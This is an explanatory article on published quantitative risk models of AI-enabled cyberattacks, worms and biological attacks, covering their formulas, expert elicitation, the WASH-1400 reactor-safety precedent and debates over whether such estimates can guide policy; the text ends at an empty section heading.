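# Critical reception and validation of published frontier AI risk models

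## The published models and how they reach a number

A quantitative risk model combines estimates of attackers, attempts, success and damage into an estimate of harm. Nuclear engineers have long used this approach, and since 2025 a handful of research groups have applied it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They have mostly modeled how much those systems might help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

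The groups were reacting to the way AI companies manage risk. A company's safety policy usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, rather than levels of expected harm, that trigger safeguards. Testing can establish that a system has crossed a threshold, but the damage that would follow also depends on how many people want to do harm, how often they try, whom they attack and how much a successful attack costs the victim. A risk model puts numbers on these other factors.

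### Five models

The earliest of the five is a pilot from March 2025 by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examined one step of one attack, in which a criminal group that has used targeted emails to get into a large American company's network must create and install malicious software there. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated the group's chance of doing this without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then estimated the chance with AI, based on what a system could do on Cybench, a benchmark that tests AI systems on a fixed set of 40 hacking puzzles. Their estimates were 30–35% for the AI systems of the day and 40–65% for a system that had saturated Cybench, meaning that it solved nearly all the puzzles. The pilot did not estimate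 the amount of damage.

In December 2025 SaferAI followed it with nine complete attack models, published in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025; some citations list Barrett first). In the first, an amateur tricks a firm into paying an invoice to the wrong account, and the last is espionage by the most capable states. The others cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that knock a service offline, ransomware against small and against large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected yearly damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025 than when they had no useful AI. It was lower for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. With AI good enough to saturate the benchmarks, expected damage rose well above the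 2025 level. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes the general procedure, which SaferAI also intends for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the cyber thresholds in company policies. Amazon's, for example, applies once AI would let a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation. The team found many thresholds only weakly connected to evidence. They proposed building future ones on Bayesian networks, a kind of probability diagram explained below, and worked through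 phishing as an example. They chose not to name a threshold, so the paper is more a method for building a risk model than a result from one.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines a single danger in depth, malicious software that spreads between computers on its own and encrypts, wipes or corrupts their data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. They argue that less skilled hackers can't repeat this because it is hard to write an "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used software remotely, with high privileges, and without the victim clicking on anything. They modelled what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write one within three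 months of full-time work, assuming by default that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards. Expected damage from the first major worm attack rose by roughly $1–10 billion a year. They also asked a small panel of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the overall risk. Under the same assumption, the panel's median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and its median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

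The fifth study concerns biology, and its headline figures come from a survey rather than a prescribed calculation. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports the survey, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first as things stood and then on various assumptions about AI. The results appear in the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert gave 0.3% a year as things stood, 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and 1.25% if AI instead enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. The last estimate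 fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaking (tricking a system into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

These last figures are direct estimates, in which an expert judges the total harm, or the chance of it, using any reasoning they choose. SaferAI's nine totals are decomposed estimates, which combine separate estimates of the parts. Halstead and Righetti made both kinds.

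### The formula

Each of SaferAI's nine models multiplies four quantities:

*expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attempt*

An actor may be a person, a gang or a state. Each of the four quantities is a risk factor, and so is any smaller part of one, such as the chance that a single attack step succeeds. "Expected" means an average weighted by probability, so a 20% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, even though no year would bring exactly that loss.

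To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose 20 gangs each attack 50 companies a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attacks, 20 successes and $10 million of damage a year. Now suppose the gangs get a capable AI system, and as a result a few more gangs start attacking companies, all of them work somewhat faster, their attacks succeed a little more often, and each success does slightly more damage.

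| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$10 million** | **$32.4 million** | **× 3.24** |

The first column of figures is the baseline, the estimated risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. Uplift is the increase due to attackers having AI. It can refer to a single factor (here the probability of success rises by one percentage point, or by half) or to the total (here $22.4 million a year, or a factor of 3.24). The total more than tripled even though no single factor in the table doubled.

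To estimate a baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, Murray and colleagues began with about 700 "affiliates", crews that attack using software rented from a ransomware operator. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of about ten people, that 40% of those groups targeted companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. This leaves about 10 actors, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They settled on 200 attempts a year per group, between a ceiling of about 150, based on how much work ten people can do, and a figure of 350 derived from past attacks. Damage was about $0.8 million per successful attack, mostly recovery costs and the rest ransom. With a success rate of 6.4%, annual damage comes to 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

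The 6.4% is itself the result of multiplying probabilities. SaferAI divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, including getting in, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and getting the data out. Each model includes only the tactics that matter to its scenario, and the attacker must succeed at every one. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one has worked, and the model multiplies these estimates. A hypothetical attack with five steps, each with a 60% chance, succeeds about 8% of the time. If each step has a 70% chance, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If an attacker can try two independent ways through a step, the chance of getting through is the sum of the two chances minus their product.

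Halstead and Righetti use a shorter chain, because they count only the first major worm attack of the year. Later attacks would depend on how the world had responded to the first, by improving its defences or by producing imitators, and they chose not to model that. They sort possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the leading cyber powers, and ask two questions about each class. How likely is it that its members could launch such a worm? How likely is it that at least one of them would want to? Multiplying the answers gives the class's probability of attacking, which they write as *p*. The probability that at least one class attacks is then

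*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)*

Adding the five probabilities would double-count the years in which two classes attacked. With just two classes, at 10% and 20%, the sum is 30%, but the probability that at least one attacks is 28%. Multiplying the combined probability by the damage of one attack gives expected damage. The authors make this calculation twice, once for present abilities and once with AI-written elite exploits, and attribute the difference to AI.

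### Where the inputs come from

Modelers can estimate the baseline from police reports, security companies' surveys and case histories, though they have to fill many gaps with assumptions. They have no comparable data on how a given level of AI ability changes an attacker's chances of success, so they use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting numerical judgments, with uncertainty ranges, from specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants.

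SaferAI's version is a modified Delphi study, in which experts estimate, see and discuss each other's answers, and estimate again. For each risk factor, experts in the nine-scenario project gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The discussion was meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce agreement, and the calculations included any disagreement that remained after the second round.

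Benchmarks give experts a concrete basis for their estimates. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues picked five Cybench tasks of rising difficulty, measured by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they asked the experts to estimate the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest the AI could solve. The answers link benchmark performance to probability, so anyone can run a new AI system on the benchmark and get an estimate without consulting the experts again. A benchmark used this way is an indicator rather than a measure of the crime itself, and its puzzles may resemble the criminals' work closely or only loosely.

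The nine-scenario project added a second benchmark, BountyBench, built on 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. Murray and colleagues mostly used it for factors that involve breaking into working systems, and Cybench for those that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools. Nine cybersecurity specialists made the estimates for ransomware against smaller companies. That model had ten risk factors to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each specialist faced 50 sets of estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer the elicitation questions as five different kinds of specialist would. One human specialist then checked all the simulated uplift values for implausible ones.

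GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute described a hypothetical test result, such as the virology result above, and asked people to make forecasts assuming it had come true, rather than using a ladder of tasks. In the worm study, 21 people answered in the first wave and 17 in the second. They estimated capability and willingness, while Halstead and Righetti supplied the risk model's figure for the damage from a single attack.

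### From many estimates to one result

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their probabilistic dependencies, from which one can compute an overall probability. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. In a toy network for phishing, the chance that someone opens a message depends on whether the message is convincing. Suppose people open 40% of convincing messages and 10% of clumsy ones. If half of an attacker's messages are convincing, people will open 25% of them. If AI makes 90% of them convincing, people will open 37%. Realistic networks have many more variables but use the same kind of arithmetic.

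In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from benchmark scores to risk factors and from there to total damage. Changing a score changes the estimates for everything that depends on it. Jackson and colleagues favour this approach because it can combine different kinds of evidence, such as benchmark scores and reports on how criminals behave, and because analysts can update one part of a network as new information arrives.

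Every input is also a range, so multiplying the best guesses, as in the $102 million calculation, leaves out the experts' uncertainty. The result can also differ from the average, because the ranges are often lopsided. Suppose an expert thinks the most likely number of gangs is 20, the minimum is 10 and the maximum is 60. For quantities like this, SaferAI fits a standard curve whose average is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6. The average is then 25 gangs, which by itself would raise the invented baseline from $10 million to $12.5 million.

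Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges by drawing many random values for each input to produce a distribution for the result. In each run, the computer draws a number of actors, with likelier values coming up more often, does the same for attempts, success and damage, then multiplies the four and stores the product. SaferAI drew 100,000 samples for the published ransomware estimates. Each run takes every value from one randomly chosen expert, so that a pessimist's high figures do not mix with an optimist's low ones. The result is a spread of possible values for expected annual damage. A wide spread means that the experts are unsure, or disagree, about the average. It does not measure how much damage varies from year to year.

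Critics can question four parts of such a calculation. The inputs are the numbers taken from records, specialists or simulated experts. The structure is which factors the model contains, how finely it divides them and how it combines them. The scope is the attackers, defences and kinds of harm that the modelers chose to include. The outputs are the final estimates. Critics can dispute what the estimates can be used for and whether they can pass a test such as backtesting, which compares what a model would have predicted for a past period with the record of what happened.

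## Whether uncertain estimates are better than none

Modelers and critics agree that the published figures are very uncertain. The modelers think an uncertain figure is still more useful than a verbal judgment when readers can see how it was calculated. The critics respond that a number based on little evidence makes a guess look like a measurement, and that a government may then act on the number.

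### The modelers' case

SaferAI's argument begins with the vague wording of company safety policies. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for AI that gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A company can read that word loosely when a strict reading becomes inconvenient. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also from SaferAI, add that capability scores should be inputs to a risk model and cannot replace its result. Without an estimate of the harm, nobody can tell whether a safeguard has reduced it enough.

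Outsiders can audit explicit numbers. In the ransomware baseline of $102 million a year described above, a reader who thinks each gang makes 350 attempts a year rather than 200 can change that one entry and see the total rise to about $179 million. A reader cannot do this with the statement that ransomware is a "serious" risk. Two specialists may both use that word, one expecting AI to bring in new criminals and the other expecting it to speed up existing ones. Giving separate figures for actors and attempts would reveal their disagreement. Ordinary words for likelihood are also vaguer than they seem. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to common expressions of likelihood, their answers varied widely.

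Numerical estimates would also let a regulator limit harm directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power reactors, uses a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would model a system's risks, independent experts would audit the risk model, and regulators would allow the system's release only after comparing the result with a limit they had already announced.

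Finally, the modelers argue that a calculation can reveal causes that people have neglected. Murray and colleagues calculated how much each step of an attack holds criminals back. They took the negative logarithm of the chance of getting through the step and divided it by the total for all steps. If an attack has two steps, with success rates of 50% and 90%, the harder step accounts for 87% of the total. In the ransomware scenario that human specialists estimated, gaining higher privileges was harder than moving through the victim's network for criminals without AI, but easier for criminals with the best AI of late 2025. A company that had relied on its privilege controls might therefore decide to spend more on dividing up its network.

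SaferAI claims only relative and directional uses for its own figures, such as showing whether a risk is growing and which step contributes most. Relative claims are unaffected by errors that change the totals with and without AI by the same factor. In the invented example of the 20 gangs, starting with 200 gangs would multiply the damage by ten in both cases, so the ratio between them would stay at 3.24. A mistake about the effect of AI, however, would change the ratio. If AI raised the success rate from 2% to 6% instead of 3%, the ratio would double, and modelers have no records of this effect. Setting a limit on harm requires an absolute figure, so the estimates can't be used for that until the totals are reliable.

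### The reactor safety study

SaferAI's main precedent is WASH-1400, a 1975 study of American nuclear power plants led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. Regulators had long argued that physical barriers would contain the radioactivity from any accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue that such an accident was possible but very unlikely. They had no estimate of its probability; a 1957 government report had estimated only the worst consequences. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, began the WASH-1400 study of both probability and consequences, partly to advise Congress on the law that governs compensation for nuclear accidents.

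No commercial reactor had ever melted down, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the frequency of meltdowns from past ones. They divided the reactor into subsystems, estimated how often each would fail, and combined the estimates using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a leaking pipe, and traces its possible consequences. A fault tree starts from a failure and traces its possible causes, which are joined at "and" and "or" junctions. For example, if water can flow through either of two valves, both must jam shut to stop it, so they meet at an "and" junction. If each jams independently one time in 100, both will jam one time in 10,000.

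The word "independently" is important because one cause can disable several parts at once. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, every new relay in the emergency shutdown circuit had the same defect, a plastic coating that had not cured properly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in October 1975 and praised it highly. According to the commission's press release, a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying from a reactor accident. Critics objected, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission about the study, particularly its Executive Summary. In 1977 the commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study.

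*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed the method but found many faults in how Rasmussen's team had applied it. The reviewers couldn't determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the margins of error were much too narrow. The data were often thin, the treatment of common causes was inadequate, and some of the statistics were wrong. To estimate the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency, the team took the geometric mean (the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten) of two bounds a million times apart, a practice the reviewers called "most deplorable". With bounds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million, for instance, this gives 1 in 100,000, which looks far more definite than the knowledge behind it.

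The reviewers of WASH-1400 were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study had concluded, and they called the study "inscrutable" because its calculations were so hard to follow from start to finish. This counts against a simple version of the auditability argument. The study's assumptions were on paper, but seven specialists needed a year to review them, and most readers had only the Executive Summary, which played down both the uncertainty and the possible consequences. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an edition of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

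Hendrie (1979), chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent Congress the commission's response on 18 January. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and no longer regarded the figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable. Its staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences that were similar enough for gaps in the data not to distort the comparison. They could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, and they had to enclose the Lewis report with every copy of the study they sent out. The commission also supported wider use of the method. *Science News* (1979) ran the headline "Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC", while the commission told a correspondent that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400.

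Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. After an ordinary disturbance shut the reactor down, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified such disturbances, small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk, at a time when regulators worried mostly about larger failures. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the commission's research and regulatory priorities hardly reflected this finding.

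The accident made the study look prescient, and the study's method became a foundation of American reactor regulation. The accident supported the study's ranking of causes but couldn't confirm its estimate of the overall probability of a meltdown, because one meltdown in several hundred years of combined reactor operation is compatible with a wide range of rates. The study had also proved useful before the accident, because engineers had dealt with a valve problem that Rasmussen's team had identified as the main contributor to meltdown risk in one of the two reactor designs they examined.

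### Reactors and attackers

Rasmussen's team had engineering drawings and at least some failure records for pumps, valves and similar parts. Ransomware modelers have no equivalent of these drawings, and their incident records cover only the baseline. Lewis and colleagues recommended the method where there was adequate data or enough expertise to supply credible subjective probabilities. Their example of credible subjective judgment was the starting odds in horse racing, which closely match the results over many races. Handicappers learn the result of every race, but a specialist estimating what criminals could do with an AI system that does not yet exist has had no such feedback.

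Unlike reactor parts, attackers look for the weakest victim, abandon methods that stop working and copy the ones that succeed. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of their calculation because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. Lewis and colleagues, who endorsed the team's method, thought this omission was proper, but deliberate attacks are the whole subject of the AI misuse models.

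This is less damaging for ransomware, since criminals attempt it every day and leave records, whereas there were hardly any cases of reactor sabotage to learn from. A biological attack is much more like reactor sabotage, and a committee of the US National Academies later criticised the government's bioterrorism risk model for how it treated adversaries who adapt.

When a risk estimate proves unreliable, AI developers also have much less to fall back on than the five fields Touzet and colleagues survey: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely an accident is. When the nuclear commission withdrew its support for the overall risk figure in 1979, its engineering rules were still in force. AI developers can rarely guarantee what a system will not do, because they train it instead of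 designing it part by part.

### The sceptics' case

The best-known argument against putting numbers on AI risk concerns a different harm, human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using estimates of its probability. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them if they find them helpful. But they argue that a government must justify limits on people's freedom to the people those limits disadvantage. If it restricts the open release of AI models, for example, it must be able to tell the people who would have benefited why it believes the risk is high.

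Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. One is the frequency of similar past events. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. There is never a single correct comparison group, but the choice might change the insurer's estimate by only about 20%. Political crises are harder to match with earlier cases, and extinction through AI is harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor think the suggested comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no information about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. They call the difference between these cases one of degree, not kind.

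A forecaster can also reason from an accepted theory. Scientists have never recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones. They can use physics to extrapolate to the frequency of large impacts, and data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

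Estimates based on personal judgment differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert ended at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Forecasters' records on other questions cannot settle such a disagreement when the event is very unlikely, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why. In the experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on one question in a hundred. On those questions, their average scores under the logarithmic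 rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, differ by about 0.01, so the gap over all questions is about 0.0001. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the gap takes something like 10,000 squared, or a hundred million, forecasts. Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

A forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks can keep an excellent record, but one who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule. Forecasters therefore have a reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. If so, averaging their estimates would not remove the shared bias.

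These problems lead to the charge of false precision. People expect a number to come from some method, so they give it more weight than the same opinion in words. They are also bad at interpreting small probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, roughly a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate could seem to justify drastic measures.

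One difficulty with this position is that governments have to choose a policy even without an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and readers of their essay objected that the uncertainty should weaken confidence in this claim as well as in the opposite one.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, replied to these critics in *Science and speculation* (2026). She strongly disagrees with them about the danger but shares much of their concern for standards of evidence. She compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because looser rules would do more harm. She thinks governments that acted more readily on speculation would be likelier to ban vaccines than to regulate AI sensibly. But she worries that AI may develop too quickly for scientists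 to reach agreement in time. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached a rough consensus. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the study design failed because participants did not want to risk having to work without AI. Cotra still thinks researchers have a chance of building enough agreement to support technical standards in time.

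The argument intensified in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. US lawmakers called for new rules that same week after warnings from inside the company (Rozen, 2026, *Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers' Safety Warnings*). Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that the public takes such a number as an expert estimate based on evidence, though no field has a record of predicting extinctions. Gold accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but wants researchers to warn about dangers without giving a percentage. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk wrote that rain forecasts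 draw on physics and long records, but that a better method would not help with extinction because there is nothing to put into the equations.

### Which objections reach ransomware and epidemics

Estimates of ransomware damage can draw on police reports and company surveys. These sources are patchy, but they make estimating the baseline much more like pricing car insurance than like estimating the risk of extinction. The objection about past frequencies still applies to the uplift from AI, the part of the calculation that most interests policymakers. Computer worms have fewer precedents, with two well-documented cases from 2017, and there is no past case of a deliberately caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

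The lack of an accepted theory affects all three. Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack works if those probabilities are right, but no law of nature determines them. Extrapolating from small cyberattacks to large ones also warrants less confidence than doing the same with asteroids, because attackers may change their methods as soon as they have better tools.

Most of the argument about track records doesn't apply to ransomware, because attacks are so common. SaferAI's baseline for small and medium-sized companies implies 2,000 attempts and 128 successes a year. If the true success rate were half as large, there would be about 64 successes. Random variation from year to year would be around 11 if the attacks were independent, so a complete count for a single year could reveal the error. Complete counts don't exist, but that is a practical obstacle, not the logical one that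 Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Shared bias among the specialists would also become apparent over time, just as Narayanan and Kapoor say a biased group of election forecasters would be found out after a few elections.

The objection applies almost fully to severe biological attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts were 0.3% a year as things stood and 1.5% with AI as good as leading virologists, or about one epidemic in 330 years and one in 67. A decade without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which rate was right. But the difference matters greatly for policy, because if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. This is a milder form of the problem of a small probability attached to an enormous loss. Ordinary ransomware, at around $100 million a year in the SaferAI scenario, does not raise this problem,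 and a government could weigh it like any other crime.

Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public justification applies to all of these harms, though they accept weaker evidence for measures with lower stakes. A security team choosing which part of its network to strengthen can use a rough ranking of attack steps and revise its choice the next year. A government that wants to prohibit the release of an AI model because of a damage estimate needs to explain that estimate to the developer and to everyone who would have used the model. Here the risk models have an advantage over a bare percentage on social media, because they come with the explanation of process and evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to give.

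Modeled estimates may be more vulnerable than a bare percentage to the charge of false precision. Readers can recognise Hubinger's figure as one man's opinion, but a dollar figure from 100,000 simulated samples looks like a measurement. More samples reduce only the simulation's random error; they don't correct an expert's wrong guess. The clearest example of this risk is the press release for WASH-1400, which gave the public the figure "one in five billion" without the cautions in the long technical report. Printing a warning beside the number is at best a partial remedy. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required that the study be distributed only with its critics' report, which went further than anything the AI modelers have adopted.

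### Pricing disasters as insurers do

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation, and two co-authors want the US government to copy an exercise from terrorism insurance to estimate severe harms that have no precedent (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has sent insurers an annual "data call", in which it asks them, among other things, to estimate what an imaginary attack would cost them. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond.

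The scenarios are specific. One described a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scattering radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the wind direction and named the neighbourhoods under the plume. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injury claims, and calculate how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. One set of estimates for an attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion. The whole insurance programme costs the government $4–7 million a year to run.

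Carpenter and his co-authors think that an AI version would make officials consider countermeasures before a disaster, even if the loss figures were rough. They also expect it to calm exaggerated fears, because professional underwriters would discount the least plausible stories. They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global or set off further catastrophes, which a single-city scenario does not capture. They reply that many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already know how to estimate, and that people thought terrorism was uninsurable too in 2001.

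The terrorism exercise, however, estimates how much an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely one is. In SaferAI's formula, it would supply the damage per successful attack but not the other three factors. This narrow scope is sensible, since insurers know far more about the cost of a burnt-out data centre than about the intentions of terrorists, but it leaves open the question on which the sceptics and the modelers disagree.

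An earlier theoretical paper is more ambitious. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one team invent detailed catastrophes and that a separate team of underwriters assign both losses and probabilities to them. They start from a standard insurance model in which total losses over a period are

*X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N*

where *N* is the random number of events and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, expected losses are the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss. The terrorism exercise provides estimates of *Z*, and the underwriters would have to add the frequency behind *N*.

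Carpenter and his colleagues are more concerned that nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has imagined, a problem that arises before either estimate is made. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that no one has thought of yet. Writing scenarios regularly would move some disasters from the third group to the second. This would improve on relying on past events alone, and it answers an objection that Narayanan and Kapoor do not dwell on. But the probabilities that underwriters assigned to the new scenarios would still be subjective judgments, with the same weaknesses as any others.

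Econofact reports that insurers often doubt their ability to cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data on incidents. Carpenter and his co-authors cite official findings that the terrorism programme has strengthened the private market, but these findings do not show that insurers' loss estimates were accurate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) argues that all pricing requires data on how often losses occur and how large they are. It recommends that the government first build a database of AI incidents, like the one to which pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems, because its other proposals for making AI insurable depend on that database.

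## Whether to estimate each step of an attack or the total harm

After SaferAI published its nine cyber models, a critic objected in public discussion to estimating each step of an attack separately. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, this critic did not object to forecasting itself. The critic argued that a specialist who can judge a gang's chance of gaining higher privileges with a particular AI system can also judge how much damage criminals will do with that system in a year, and guessed that this direct estimate would be more accurate than a total calculated from estimates of the separate steps.

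### The case for asking directly

SaferAI asked its specialists about one factor at a time and described the AI system only by the hardest benchmark task it could solve. The critic would instead describe a new AI system to specialists before most people had used it, tell them everything it could do, and ask them to estimate the median annual damage.

Specialists would then know much more than a benchmark score. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the critic doubted that anyone could infer its likely impact from its scores. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its risk models. Some of its specialists had complained that the puzzle they were shown had little to do with the step they were estimating. SaferAI is adding richer evidence, such as tests in which AI systems attack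 simulated networks. That would improve estimates of individual steps too, but the critic expected direct estimates of total harm to do better even if both groups of specialists had the same full description of the AI system.

One critic objected to calculating the total harm mechanically from somebody else's model, because a formula contains only the factors its designers chose. Someone estimating the total directly can allow for anything else that seems important, such as criminals rushing into a crime that has become profitable, or victims improving their defences after heavy losses. The critic accepted that explicit calculations are easier to audit, and was happy for specialists to build rough models of their own to explain their forecasts.

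Murray and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their methodology paper. A specialist may know roughly how often a state's hackers get into a well-defended network without knowing how they do it. Modelers who split that step into separate routes will miss some. Statisticians often add a "leak" term to this kind of model, a small probability that the event happens in a way the model doesn't include. SaferAI set the leak to zero for simplicity. A 2% chance of success by unlisted routes would raise the success rate in its ransomware baseline from 6.4% to 8.3%, and annual damage from $102 million to about $132 million.

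The critic also attacked one of SaferAI's reasons for preferring narrow questions, that specialists agree on them more easily. If specialists agree about every step but give very different estimates of the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine or about something missing from the model. The published range will leave out that disagreement if the modelers collect only the answers on which specialists agree and supply the formula themselves. In the invented example of the 20 gangs, the formula would give the same total for two specialists who accept every input, even if only one of them thinks that a higher success rate would attract more gangs.

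### SaferAI's defence

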